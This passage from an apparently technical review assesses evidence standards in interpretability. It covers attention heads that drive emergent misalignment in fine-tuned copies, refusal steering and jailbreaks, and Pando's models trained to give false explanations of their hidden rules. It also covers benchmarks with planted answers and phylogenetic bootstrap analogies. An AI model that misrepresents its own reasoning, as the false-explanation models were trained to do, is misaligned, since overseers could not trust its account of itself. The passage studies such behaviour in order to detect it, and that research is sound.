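|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced, average | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Every chosen set reduced misalignment more than all ten of its random sets, and responses stayed coherent. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the behaviour. More random sets would strengthen it, since ten can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, for any one copy. The test also used only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each. Matching the random heads to the chosen ones by output size would rule out that the chosen heads just have a larger effect on everything the model does.

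For the transfer test, the researchers moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. They measured how strongly the recipient preferred a fixed misaligned response to an aligned one:

recovery = (preference with donor's heads − preference with original heads) / (preference with own heads − preference with original heads)

A recovery of 1 means that the donor's heads have the same effect as the recipient's own. Average recovery ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the finance copy, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical copy. As expected, putting a copy's own outputs back changed nothing.

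These ratios show that the heads are partly interchangeable, but all the donors were harmful fine-tunes. A harmless medical fine-tune might also have scored above zero if some of the effect comes from fine-tuning in general. The ratios also measure preferences between fixed responses written by the medical copy, and may not carry over to what the models write themselves.

### Another model

Different models don't share heads or directions, so the analyst needs a map from one model to the other. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learns such a map from a small model to a larger one in the same family. The map converts a steering vector *v* into *Av* + *p*, where *A* is a matrix and *p* is a fixed offset. Since *p* is the same for every vector, the analyst should also steer with *p* alone. If *p* alone works equally well, nothing specific to *v* has transferred.

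*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) instead maps an activation into the second model's space, applies that model's steering vector, and maps only the resulting change back.

A random direction is a good control for agreement between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how well pairs of models agreed on which parts of a prompt influenced their outputs, then repeated the measurement with random directions in place of the one that mattered for the output. About a quarter of the agreement remained. Reporting only the raw score would have counted that quarter as evidence that the models relied on the same parts of the prompt.

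### When success misleads

An intervention can produce the predicted output through a route the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with three hidden nodes. Node 1 copies the input but doesn't affect the output. Node 2 is always 0, but if it were active, the output would include twice its value. Node 3 copies the input and passes it to the output.

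Suppose the inputs are 1 and 5, and an analyst patches the direction that combines nodes 1 and 2 equally. The two runs differ by 4 in node 1 and by 0 in node 2, so the patch adds 2 to each. The output rises by 2 × 2 = 4, from 1 to 5, just as it would if the analyst had patched node 3. The patch uses a difference in node 1, which is irrelevant to the output, to activate node 2, which was dormant. To detect this, the analyst can remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output. This leaves only node 2, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch does nothing.

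*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) showed that common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but the paper offers no general way to tell when it does harm.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models to see whether interventions would use them. They tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which direction to patch by optimizing for the desired answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways drove neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended on those pathways.

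Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This worked much better than measuring how far the patched activation was from natural ones, which did not help. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance because the successes that used planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than the other successes were.

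In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on such out-of-range activity. This is reassuring about only one kind of dormant pathway, because the same test caught 80–94% of the cases where planted pathways used out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those where each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. Qwen2.5-7B was also an exception: when the researchers barred DAS from the most important directions, about 30% of its few successes on verb agreement looked suspicious.

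An effect can also be too large. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares patching learned directions with patching the whole activation, which involves no learning. In one small model, replacing the whole final activation changed the output by exactly as much as replacing the input did, while patching a direction learned by DAS changed it three times as much. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of −2. The learned direction therefore has a larger effect because it leaves out the parts of the activation that counteract it, not because it isolates the concept unusually well.

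Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of maximising the effect, and most of the excess disappeared. An analyst who reports a learned intervention should also report the effect of patching the whole activation.

### When failure misleads

An ablation may have no effect because another pathway compensates, as in the two-node network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this compensation between attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports it in several model families, but the repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot.

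Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this is not repair. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score of the correct answer, and another component responds to it by subtracting 2. Removing the neuron also removes the opposition, so the score falls by only 3, even though nothing new has switched on. The neuron's total effect is 3 and its direct effect is 5, so 3 is an underestimate only if the goal is to measure the direct effect.

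To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention. They used models that judge statements true or false, and set the most important neurons to a dose *λ*. A dose of 1 is normal activity, −1 is the activity from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They predicted that a later component's contribution would follow a straight line:

contribution = baseline + *γλ*

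A component with a negative *γ* is called a counterweight because it opposes the signal even in the unmodified model. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the values at intermediate doses well, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

This is strong evidence of standing opposition in this task. It doesn't show that all compensation works this way, because the researchers had chosen components that write words related to truth or falsity. A true backup, such as the second node in the two-node network, wouldn't follow a line, because removing it has no effect until the first node is gone.

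When an intervention fails to transfer, the analyst should try several strengths and also disable the suspected backup component along with the original one. They should report exactly how they ablated a component, because setting it to zero and setting it to its average are interventions of different strengths, and two teams using different methods can get different results without either being wrong.

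### Which claims the evidence permits

*Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. Evidence at one level doesn't support claims at the next. The paper's main example is refusal.

| Level | Question | Claim it permits | Claim it doesn't permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
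| Intervention | Does changing them alter how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, which change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have worked here | The same change would work on other prompts |

A steering vector that makes a model refuse is evidence of a way to control refusal, but we need more evidence to claim that the model itself represents refusal along that vector. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect transfers to other kinds of text, is specific to the concept, and combines predictably with other interventions. Similarly, activation patching can show that a component is sufficient to change a behaviour without showing that it is necessary.

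Some researchers describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Claims about activations seem easier to verify, because an analyst can rerun the same prompt with the activations changed and see what happens. Claims about concepts such as honesty are much harder to verify, because nobody knows which change to the activations would alter honesty and nothing else.

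In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. Their estimate depended on how they interpreted everyday verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

Some researchers take the more pragmatic view that a method is good if it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks, whatever it reveals about mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass that task but fail at the real goal. The disagreement matters little to someone who will use a steering vector only on prompts like those already tested, but much more to someone relying on it to stop jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

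## Testing the checks on models with known answers

How much confidence a passed check adds depends on its hit rate, the share of correct analyses that pass, and its false-alarm rate, the share of wrong analyses that pass. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio of a pass. Researchers can't measure either rate on an ordinary language model because they don't know which analyses are correct, so they use models in which they have planted the answer. Biologists similarly test their methods on family trees produced in a laboratory, and economists test theirs against randomised trials.

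### Ways to plant an answer

The simplest way to test a check is to make artificial activations. A researcher chooses some feature directions, switches on a few at random for each sample, adds them up, and trains an SAE on only the sums. Because the researcher knows the true directions, they can compare them with the features the SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested their ideas about L0 this way. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) makes the data more like language. Some of its 16,384 features are far more common than others, and many are active only when a broader "parent" feature is active too.

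Artificial activations can test an SAE but not a circuit, because no model produced them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) solves this by compiling readable programs into transformer weights. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiler turns the step "is this token an x?" into an MLP and the averaging step into an attention head, and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. The program is then the correct circuit. But compiled transformers are very different from trained ones, since most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction.

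In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to follow such programs. During training they replaced one of the program's internal values with its value on another input, made the same swap in the matching part of the transformer, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. Parts of the transformer outside the intended circuit could still affect the output, so they also intervened on those parts and penalised any change in the output.

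Researchers can use the resulting 86 transformers to settle some comparisons that were unclear before. A search called ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but a version that uses integrated gradients was competitive. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on the collection to test whether language models can work out what each of 163 circuit components does.

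Researchers can also fine-tune an ordinary language model to follow a hidden rule. They then know which rule the model follows, but not where in its weights the rule is.

### Good reconstruction with few of the right features

Korznikov and colleagues, who built the SAEs with frozen random parts, also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. A true feature can be counted as recovered if some SAE feature has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.35 with a true feature.

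When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The three other designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200), yet they explained about 67% of the variance.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the least common in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

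Feature frequencies help explain how an SAE could miss so much and still reconstruct well. An SAE that learns only the most common 8% of features already covers about 55% of all activity. But if the 43% that TopK learned were also the most common, they would cover nearly 99%. TopK's explained variance was still no higher, so that statistic could not distinguish the best SAE from the rest.

An analyst might have found 71% suspiciously low, since the fully trained SAE on Gemma explained 85%. No other layer statistic would obviously have helped, because L0 was correct by design. Comparing designs would have been the most useful check. TopK recovered about 1,400 true features and each of the others fewer than 300, so in a comparison with any one of them, more than 1,000 of TopK's features would have had no close match. Comparing the three weaker designs only with one another would have revealed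 less, because they mostly found the same common features.

Retraining with new seeds would probably also have exposed the problem, since a feature that matches no true direction is unlikely to reappear. But reruns can't reveal rare features that every run misses. A frozen-decoder control might not have helped at all. On Gemma, the trained SAE explained far more variance than the one with a frozen decoder, and an SAE that had learned only the common features could pass the control in the same way.

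### When agreement between seeds tracks recovery

Song and colleagues tested whether PW-MCC, their score for agreement between seeds, could serve as a proxy for true recovery. They measured recovery with the same formula, but matched the SAE's features to the planted directions instead of to another run's features.

The simplest test had 16 true features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. TopK SAEs had a recovery score of 0.97, while SAEs with the older sparsity penalty scored 0.63. For both, seed agreement ended up close to the recovery score. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions would also score about 0.6, so seed agreement distinguished near-complete success from near-complete failure in this test.

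These SAEs had the right number of features, and the TopK ones had the right L0. The match was looser when the number of features was wrong.

| Size of the SAE | True features | SAE features | Recovery | Seed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too large | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too small | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An SAE that is too large can learn several near-copies of one true feature, and different seeds may settle on different copies. Song and colleagues conclude that an SAE can recover the true features well even when agreement between seeds is low. That is partly right, but recovery is averaged over only the 80 SAE features matched to a true one, while seed agreement is averaged over all 160. The recovery score of 0.95 therefore doesn't show that the other 80 correspond to any true feature.

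SAEs for language models are more likely to be too small, and the evidence for that case is weak. In related tests with 800 true features, 80 SAE features and 20 dimensions, recovery was 0.74 and seed agreement was 0.62. Random directions would score nearly 0.7 on recovery and a little over 0.5 on seed agreement, so neither result is far above chance. Arranging the true features into 100 groups raised seed agreement to 0.67 but left recovery almost unchanged. An analyst who compared those two cases by seed agreement would have wrongly concluded that recovery had improved.

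There is also a theorem behind the use of seed agreement. Suppose no two different combinations of *k* features produce the same activation, a requirement called the spark condition. Then any two SAEs that meet it and perfectly reconstruct a suitable dataset with *k* features at a time must have learned the same features, apart from their order and scale. For *d* features, the suitable dataset in the proof has this many samples:

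*n* = *k* × (number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*)²

With 16 features and three active, the theorem's guarantee requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 samples. The experiment used 50,000, so the guarantee didn't cover even the successful test. With 16,384 features and 64 active, the required number is far larger than any possible dataset. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for how seed agreement behaves in practice.

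Seed agreement can also mislead in both directions. Song and colleagues warn that when L0 is too low, high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean that every run has found the same incomplete set of features. But an analyst who accepted only features that reappear across runs would reject some real ones. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, this rule would accept close to 100% of the isolated features but only about 25% of those that shared a plane.

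### Scoring a perfect answer

Planted features also make it possible to build a perfect SAE and score it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* scored one on three common measures of SAE quality, alongside 35 SAEs trained on the data from *SynthSAEBench*. The perfect SAE had the true directions and exact activations of the 4,096 most common features.

One measure, spurious correlation removal, measures how much of a deliberately biased classifier's bias disappears when the analyst removes the features behind it. At its usual setting of 10 features removed, it ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the perfect one. Its rank correlation with true recovery was 0.65 at that setting but −0.64 with 500 features removed, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Another measure, targeted probe perturbation, had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery at its usual setting.

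Sparse probing did much better. Its correlation with recovery was between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts the SAE could be expected to represent. But it didn't distinguish between good SAEs. On one set of tasks, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 99%, while their true recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. High probing accuracy is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement, but a poor way to choose between SAEs that meet it.

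### From error rates to a likelihood ratio

Circuits are usually scored on faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this metric gave the higher score to the worse of two circuits of equal size. They defined the better circuit as the one that more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts or, on one task, a correct answer. This tests behaviour rather than mechanism, but the planted circuits in ten InterpBench models scored 97–100% on it.

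They ran four automatic searches on those ten models and on four tasks in ordinary pretrained models. To compute faithfulness, they replaced the signals from outside the circuit with activations from another prompt, average activations, or zeros, then compared the output probabilities with the full model's.

Suppose an analyst has two circuits, A and B, for a pretrained model and no reason to favour either. Using activations from another prompt, faithfulness prefers the worse circuit in 18.0% of pairs. If A is better, the score prefers A about 82% of the time, which is the hit rate. If B is better, it still prefers A 18% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. When the score prefers A, the likelihood ratio is therefore:

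0.82 / 0.18 = 4.6

Even odds become 4.6 to 1, so the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 82%. The same calculation gives a ratio for every setting.

| Outside signals replaced with | Wrong choice, planted | Likelihood ratio, planted | Wrong choice, pretrained | Likelihood ratio, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 8.7% | 10.5 | 18.0% | 4.6 |
| Average activations | 12.0% | 7.3 | 27.6% | 2.6 |
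| Zeros | 28.9% | 2.5 | 41.2% | 1.4 |

These ratios are somewhat too high because the error rates count tied pairs as correct choices. The comparison between rows also slightly favours the faithfulness score that replaces outside signals with activations from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues tested behaviour the same way. Even a ratio of 1.4 would raise a probability of 50% only to 59%, so faithfulness computed with zeros is weak evidence for choosing between circuits found by these searches.

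Using several faithfulness scores helps less than an analyst might hope. Geng and colleagues computed two more scores based on the gap between correct and incorrect answers. In the pretrained models, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%. The main score was wrong about 29% of the time across the three kinds of replacement. If the other two were wrong equally often and all three erred independently, they would all be wrong in about 2.4% of comparisons.

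Geng and colleagues attribute many wrong choices to the replaced signals, which put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the full model. They took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals. For 96 pairs, restoring one particular set of signals corrected the ranking on new prompts too. But they tried up to 50 sets for each pair and did not report how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking. The result shows that the replaced signals can change which circuit ranks higher, but it is weaker evidence that restoring signals makes the score more accurate in general.

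Measuring a check's hit rate and false-alarm rate requires enough planted cases. If 1 of 50 wrong analyses passes the check, the estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 11%. If 80% of correct analyses pass, the estimated likelihood ratio is 40, but it could be as low as 7.5.

### Models that do not explain themselves

An interpretability method can also seem useful when it only reveals what the analyst could have learned by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to rule this out. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma 2 model to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. Each input had ten labelled fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each tree used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third to give a false explanation based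 on unrelated fields, and the rest had no training in explanation.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers and tried to infer the rule. Another language model then used the inferred rule to predict the answers to the remaining 90 inputs. In some runs GPT-5.1 also received the output of one interpretability method on the same ten inputs, or the explanation the model gave when prompted with its answer and the word "because". The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

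| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

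When the models' explanations of themselves were truthful, prompting for them worked better than any method that examined the models' internals. Otherwise, gradient methods helped most. Plain gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of them, improved on the examples alone by 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points. SAE features, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as though it were the last, made little or no difference.

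These gains are modest. A simple program that knew the rules were decision trees, but never looked inside the models, made predictions by taking a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1% on models with no explanation training and 78.5% on those with false explanations, where it almost matched relevance patching. Relevance patching was much more useful for finding which fields mattered. On models with no explanation training, it raised the score for this from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Much of that advantage disappeared in the predictions because GPT-5.1 also had to work out the exact thresholds.

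Zhong and colleagues then examined what the methods measured in 80 models that decided whether to buy a car. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, 19% for plain gradients and 2% for the logit lens. Which field it was explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, so the logit lens tended to favour the same fields whatever rule the model had learned. Such scores could look stable in reruns, but an analyst could expose the problem by running the method on a model trained to follow a different rule, a null control that changes only the rule.

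### Whether planted mechanisms resemble learned ones

One objection to all these tests is that a mechanism planted by a researcher may be unlike anything a model would learn by itself. This is hard to avoid, because when researchers let a model learn its own mechanism, they can't be sure which one it learned.

InterpBench's transformers probably contain few of the redundant pathways that make circuits so hard to identify in ordinary models. Each transformer is trained to match its program even under interventions, so training would penalise a backup pathway that restored the output after an intervention on the main one. A check that fails because of redundancy, as most would on the two-node network, could therefore still perform very well on InterpBench.

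Zhong and colleagues reply that an easy test is still informative when methods fail it. Their rules were short and every relevant field had a label, so a method that can't help there is unlikely to help with a real audit. This argument supports drawing conclusions from failures but not from successes. It also assumes that the planted case is easier in every way that matters, which may not be true for the SAEs and transcoders in *Pando*. They came from a public collection and were not retrained on the fine-tuned models. The *Circuit-Diff* experiments showed that a transcoder trained before fine-tuning can fit badly exactly where fine-tuning has changed the model. That mismatch may partly explain why SAE features and circuit tracing failed.

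Another reply is to make planted models more realistic and measure the improvement. Gupta and colleagues found that the weights of their InterpBench transformers were distributed much more like those of naturally trained transformers than compiled weights were. They also removed the components that ACDC had rejected at various thresholds and recorded the remaining accuracy. The results for InterpBench correlated more strongly with those for natural models than the results for compiled transformers did. This is good evidence that InterpBench is better than compiled models for testing ACDC, but the natural models were also small networks trained on simple tasks.

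Geng and colleagues tested more directly whether results from planted models carry over to pretrained ones, and their findings are less encouraging. Choosing by faithfulness was wrong about twice as often in pretrained models as in planted ones when outside signals came from other prompts or were averages. The ranking of search methods also changed. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients produced the best circuits, on average, in all ten planted models but on only one of the four pretrained tasks. The two groups differ in their tasks as well as in how their mechanisms arose, so planting may not be the only cause of these differences.

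Results can also change from one artificial dataset to another. The correlation between spurious correlation removal and true recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the synthetic data, so a single planted model could have made the measure look either excellent or useless. Analysts should plant answers in several ways and use the least favourable likelihood ratio. They should give priority to results from pretrained models where these are available. For example, an analyst comparing two circuits by faithfulness would use a ratio of at most 4.6 instead of 10.5.

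## How phylogenetics tests trees nobody observed

Outside a few laboratory experiments, biologists can't check their conclusions about the history of life against a known answer, so they have had to find other tests. A phylogenetic tree is a diagram of how species descend from common ancestors. Its tips are usually living species, each fork is a population that split in two, and a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Most of the splits happened before anyone could observe them, and DNA doesn't survive in fossils long enough to settle the matter. Biologists therefore infer the branching from similarities between species, usually in the sequences of genes they share. Even ten species can form more than 34 million different rooted trees.

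### Felsenstein's bootstrap

In the early 1980s, biologists usually reported the best tree, or several tied for best, with no estimate of the error. Felsenstein (1985), in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*, adapted the bootstrap to provide one. The data are a table with a row for each species and a column for each character, which is any trait that can differ between species, from the shape of a tooth to the letter at one position in a gene. For a table with *n* columns, the procedure is:

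1. Draw *n* columns at random with replacement, keeping every species.
2. Build a tree from the new table with the same method as before.
3. Repeat these two steps many times.
4. For each clade, count the share of the trees that contain it. This share is the clade's bootstrap support.

Analysts who bootstrap a circuit do the same with prompts in place of characters.

Felsenstein's example was a table of nine characters for ten fossil horses. Parsimony, which prefers the tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes, produced ten tied trees with 29 changes each, and all ten contained the same four clades. Anyone who judged the clades by this agreement would have accepted all four. But in 50 bootstrap samples, only one of the four came close to 95% support, appearing 47 times. The others appeared about two-thirds of the time.

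A short calculation shows how much evidence 95% support represents. Suppose *c* characters support a clade and no character contradicts it. The clade will then appear in a bootstrap tree if the sample includes at least one of those *c* characters. Each draw misses all of them with probability 1 − *c*/*n*, so the probability that the whole sample misses them is:

(1 − *c*/*n*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*c*)

If three characters support a clade and none conflict with it, the chance that a bootstrap resample omits all three is about e^(−3), or 0.05, so the clade has about 95% support. Two characters give 86% and one gives 63%, and the size of the table hardly changes these figures.

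However, 95% support doesn't always mean a 5% risk of error. In the worst case for three species, all three lineages separate at the same moment, and each character is equally likely to support any of the three possible pairs. The second and third characters then both agree with the first by chance 1/3 × 1/3 = 11% of the time. Felsenstein noted that in this case three unanimous characters are not significant at the 5% level, whereas four are.

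The bootstrap also assumes that characters evolve independently. If 50 correlated measurements of a skull carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, it will overstate the support. Felsenstein called this the most serious challenge to the method in practice. Analysts who resample prompts written from a single template have the same problem.

Even when characters are independent, bootstrap support measures how stable a clade is across resampled characters, not the chance that the clade is real. Felsenstein wrote that the bootstrap's confidence interval contains "not the true phylogeny, but the phylogeny that would be estimated" from repeated samples of characters.

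### Support as repeatability and as accuracy

Many biologists read bootstrap support as a measure of accuracy anyway. Hillis and Bull (1993), in *An Empirical-Test of Bootstrapping as a Method for Assessing Confidence*, used computer simulations and a tree of viruses grown in a laboratory to test it as a measure of both accuracy and repeatability, the chance of finding the same clade with new characters. As a measure of repeatability, support was right on average but so imprecise that they called it virtually useless.

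Bootstrap support usually underestimated accuracy. Clades with at least 70% support usually had at least a 95% chance of being real. This held when all lineages evolved at equal rates, the tree was symmetric, and no more than 20% of characters changed between one fork and the next. When rates were very high or very unequal, support above 50% overstated accuracy. Soltis and Soltis (2003) observe in *Applying the Bootstrap in Phylogeny Reconstruction* that many biologists adopted the 70% threshold without regard to these conditions, although equal rates and symmetry are quite unrealistic.

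*Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees* (Efron, Halloran and Holmes, 1996) disputes Hillis and Bull's claim that the bootstrap is biased. The original data contain one round of sampling error, and a bootstrap sample adds a second, so bootstrap results have about twice the variance around the truth. Bootstrap trees will therefore match the true tree less often than the original estimate does, even when the bootstrap is working properly. The correct procedure is to compare the bootstrap trees with the estimated tree and use the differences to judge how far the estimate might be from the true tree.

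Efron and colleagues did find a smaller problem, which they illustrated with a simple model where the data are a point on a plane and each tree occupies a region. Suppose the point is 1.5 standard errors from a rival tree's region. If the boundary between the regions is straight, the bootstrap gives 93.3% support, the same as a standard significance test. If the rival's region is a disc with a radius of 3 standard errors, the bootstrap gives 94.9% and the test gives 91.4%, so the bootstrap is overconfident. If the boundary curved the other way, the bootstrap would be too cautious.

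The boundaries for real trees have far too many dimensions to draw, but resampling a second time, from a point on the boundary, can estimate the effect of their curvature. For one pair of malaria parasites, this correction lowered the confidence level from 96.5% to 94.2%. The change in confidence is small, but it raises the apparent risk of error from 3.5% to 5.8%.

The two papers conflict less than the exchange suggests. Efron and colleagues showed that bootstrap support is close to the probability that a clade is real if the analyst starts with no information about which data patterns are likely. In the favourable simulations of Hillis and Bull, true clades were probably fairly easy to recover, so a clade with 70% support had a more than 70% chance of being real. Converting support into a probability therefore requires an assumption about how hard the tree is to recover. Efron and colleagues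 also explicitly assumed that characters are independent.

### Long-branch attraction

A method can also be wrong in a way that more data makes worse. In *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, Felsenstein (1978) proved this for a tree of four species. In the true tree, A is most closely related to B, and C to D. A and C have evolved quickly, so their branches are long.

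Each character has two states, 0 and 1. Let *P* be the probability that a character changes along the branch to A or to C. Let *Q* be the probability of a change along each of the other three branches, which lead to B, to D, and from one pair to the other. Parsimony can use only characters that divide the species two against two. With *P* = 0.4 and *Q* = 0.1, these are their frequencies:

| Species in the same state | Tree supported | Share of all characters |
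|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | The true tree | 6.8% |
| A with C, B with D | A wrong tree | 12.4% |
| A with D, B with C | Another wrong tree | 5.2% |

A and C, the two long branches, often match because each has changed to the same state independently. Parsimony treats these matches as inherited from a common ancestor, so it groups A and C together. This error is called long-branch attraction.

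By a rough calculation, a typical sample of 100 characters would give the wrong tree almost 90% bootstrap support, and a typical sample of 1,000 would give it more than 99.9%. The bootstrap can't reveal the problem because it resamples data that already contain an excess of misleading characters. With more data, that excess appears more consistently across the resamples.

Felsenstein showed that parsimony settles on the true tree with enough data only if:

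*P*² ≤ *Q*(1 − *Q*)

In the example, *P*² is 0.16 and *Q*(1 − *Q*) is 0.09. The method can fail even when change is rare. If *Q* is 0.01, a *P* of 0.1 is enough, because two parallel changes on the long branches are then slightly more likely than one change on the short branch between the pairs.

Maximum likelihood avoids the error in this example. It uses a model of how characters change to find the tree that makes the observed data most probable. With the right model, it converges on the true tree as data are added. But if the model underestimates how often species change in parallel, maximum likelihood can favor the same wrong tree as parsimony, with support for that tree also growing as data are added.

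Felsenstein admitted that the four-species model was unrealistic, since real characters don't all follow the same probabilities. But he argued that biologists should consider their methods "guilty until proven innocent," and that they couldn't defend a method by pointing out that the model was unrealistic.

### Testing the model and adding species

Some results from real data look like long-branch attraction. In *Suppression of long-branch attraction artefacts in the animal phylogeny*, Lartillot, Brinkmann and Philippe (2007) studied where nematodes, a group of fast-evolving worms, belong among the animals. To find the root of a tree, biologists include an outgroup, a set of species known to lie outside the group of interest. With fungi as the outgroup, a standard model placed nematodes outside the group that contains insects and vertebrates. When the researchers added closer relatives of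 the animals being studied to the outgroup, the same model placed nematodes beside the arthropods, the group that includes insects.

The two positions contradict each other, yet the model gave each a probability of 1. Fungi are only distantly related to animals, so the branch connecting them is long, and it probably attracted the nematodes. The added species broke up that branch.

The researchers then tried a model called CAT, which allows each position in a protein to have its own preferred amino acids. It placed nematodes beside arthropods with either outgroup. Preferring a model because it gives the expected tree could be called circular, so the researchers also tested whether each model could have produced the data, by simulating proteins from each fitted model and comparing them with the real ones.

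| | Standard model | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel changes and reversals per position, inferred from real data | 2.82 | 4.18 |
| The same, in simulated data | 2.20 | 4.18 |
| Different amino acids per position, real data | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| The same, in simulated data | 3.45 | 2.95 |

The standard model predicted too many different amino acids at each position and too few parallel changes. If a position alternates between two or three amino acids, unrelated species will match there a third to a half of the time. If all 20 were equally likely, they would match only a twentieth of the time, so under a model closer to that assumption, many coincidences will look like shared ancestry. The results were similar whichever of the two trees the researchers assumed, which answers much of the objection that the test is circular. But even the CAT model failed the test on amino acid variety, with a p-value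 of 0.007.

Tests of model adequacy check whether a model fits the data, which the bootstrap can't do. In *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models*, Chen, Kenney and colleagues (2019) explain that low bootstrap support is a reason to collect more data, whereas an inadequate model needs to be replaced with a better one. Choosing the best of several models doesn't ensure adequacy, because all of them may be bad.

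Their own test sorts the positions in a set of DNA sequences into *K* bins according to how often each of the four DNA letters appears there. It then compares the observed count *O* in each bin with the count *E* that the model predicts:

*X*² = sum over bins of (*O* − *E*)²/*E*

If the model is right, *X*² should follow a chi-squared distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. On some real data, the test rejected even the most complex standard model of DNA change, while an older test had failed to reject much simpler ones. The tree may still be right when the model is rejected, because some faults in a model barely affect the branching. A pass means little unless the test has enough power to detect faults that substantially affect the branching.

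Adding species can help even when the model stays the same, as it did for the nematodes, but it can also lower bootstrap support. Soltis and Soltis cite a study in which average support was 92% with a random sample of 16 species and 67% with all 140, although other research had found that trees with more species tend to be more accurate. After Efron and colleagues' correction, support stayed near 95%. An analyst who chose between the two datasets by uncorrected support would have picked the smaller one.

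### When most genes don't show the branch

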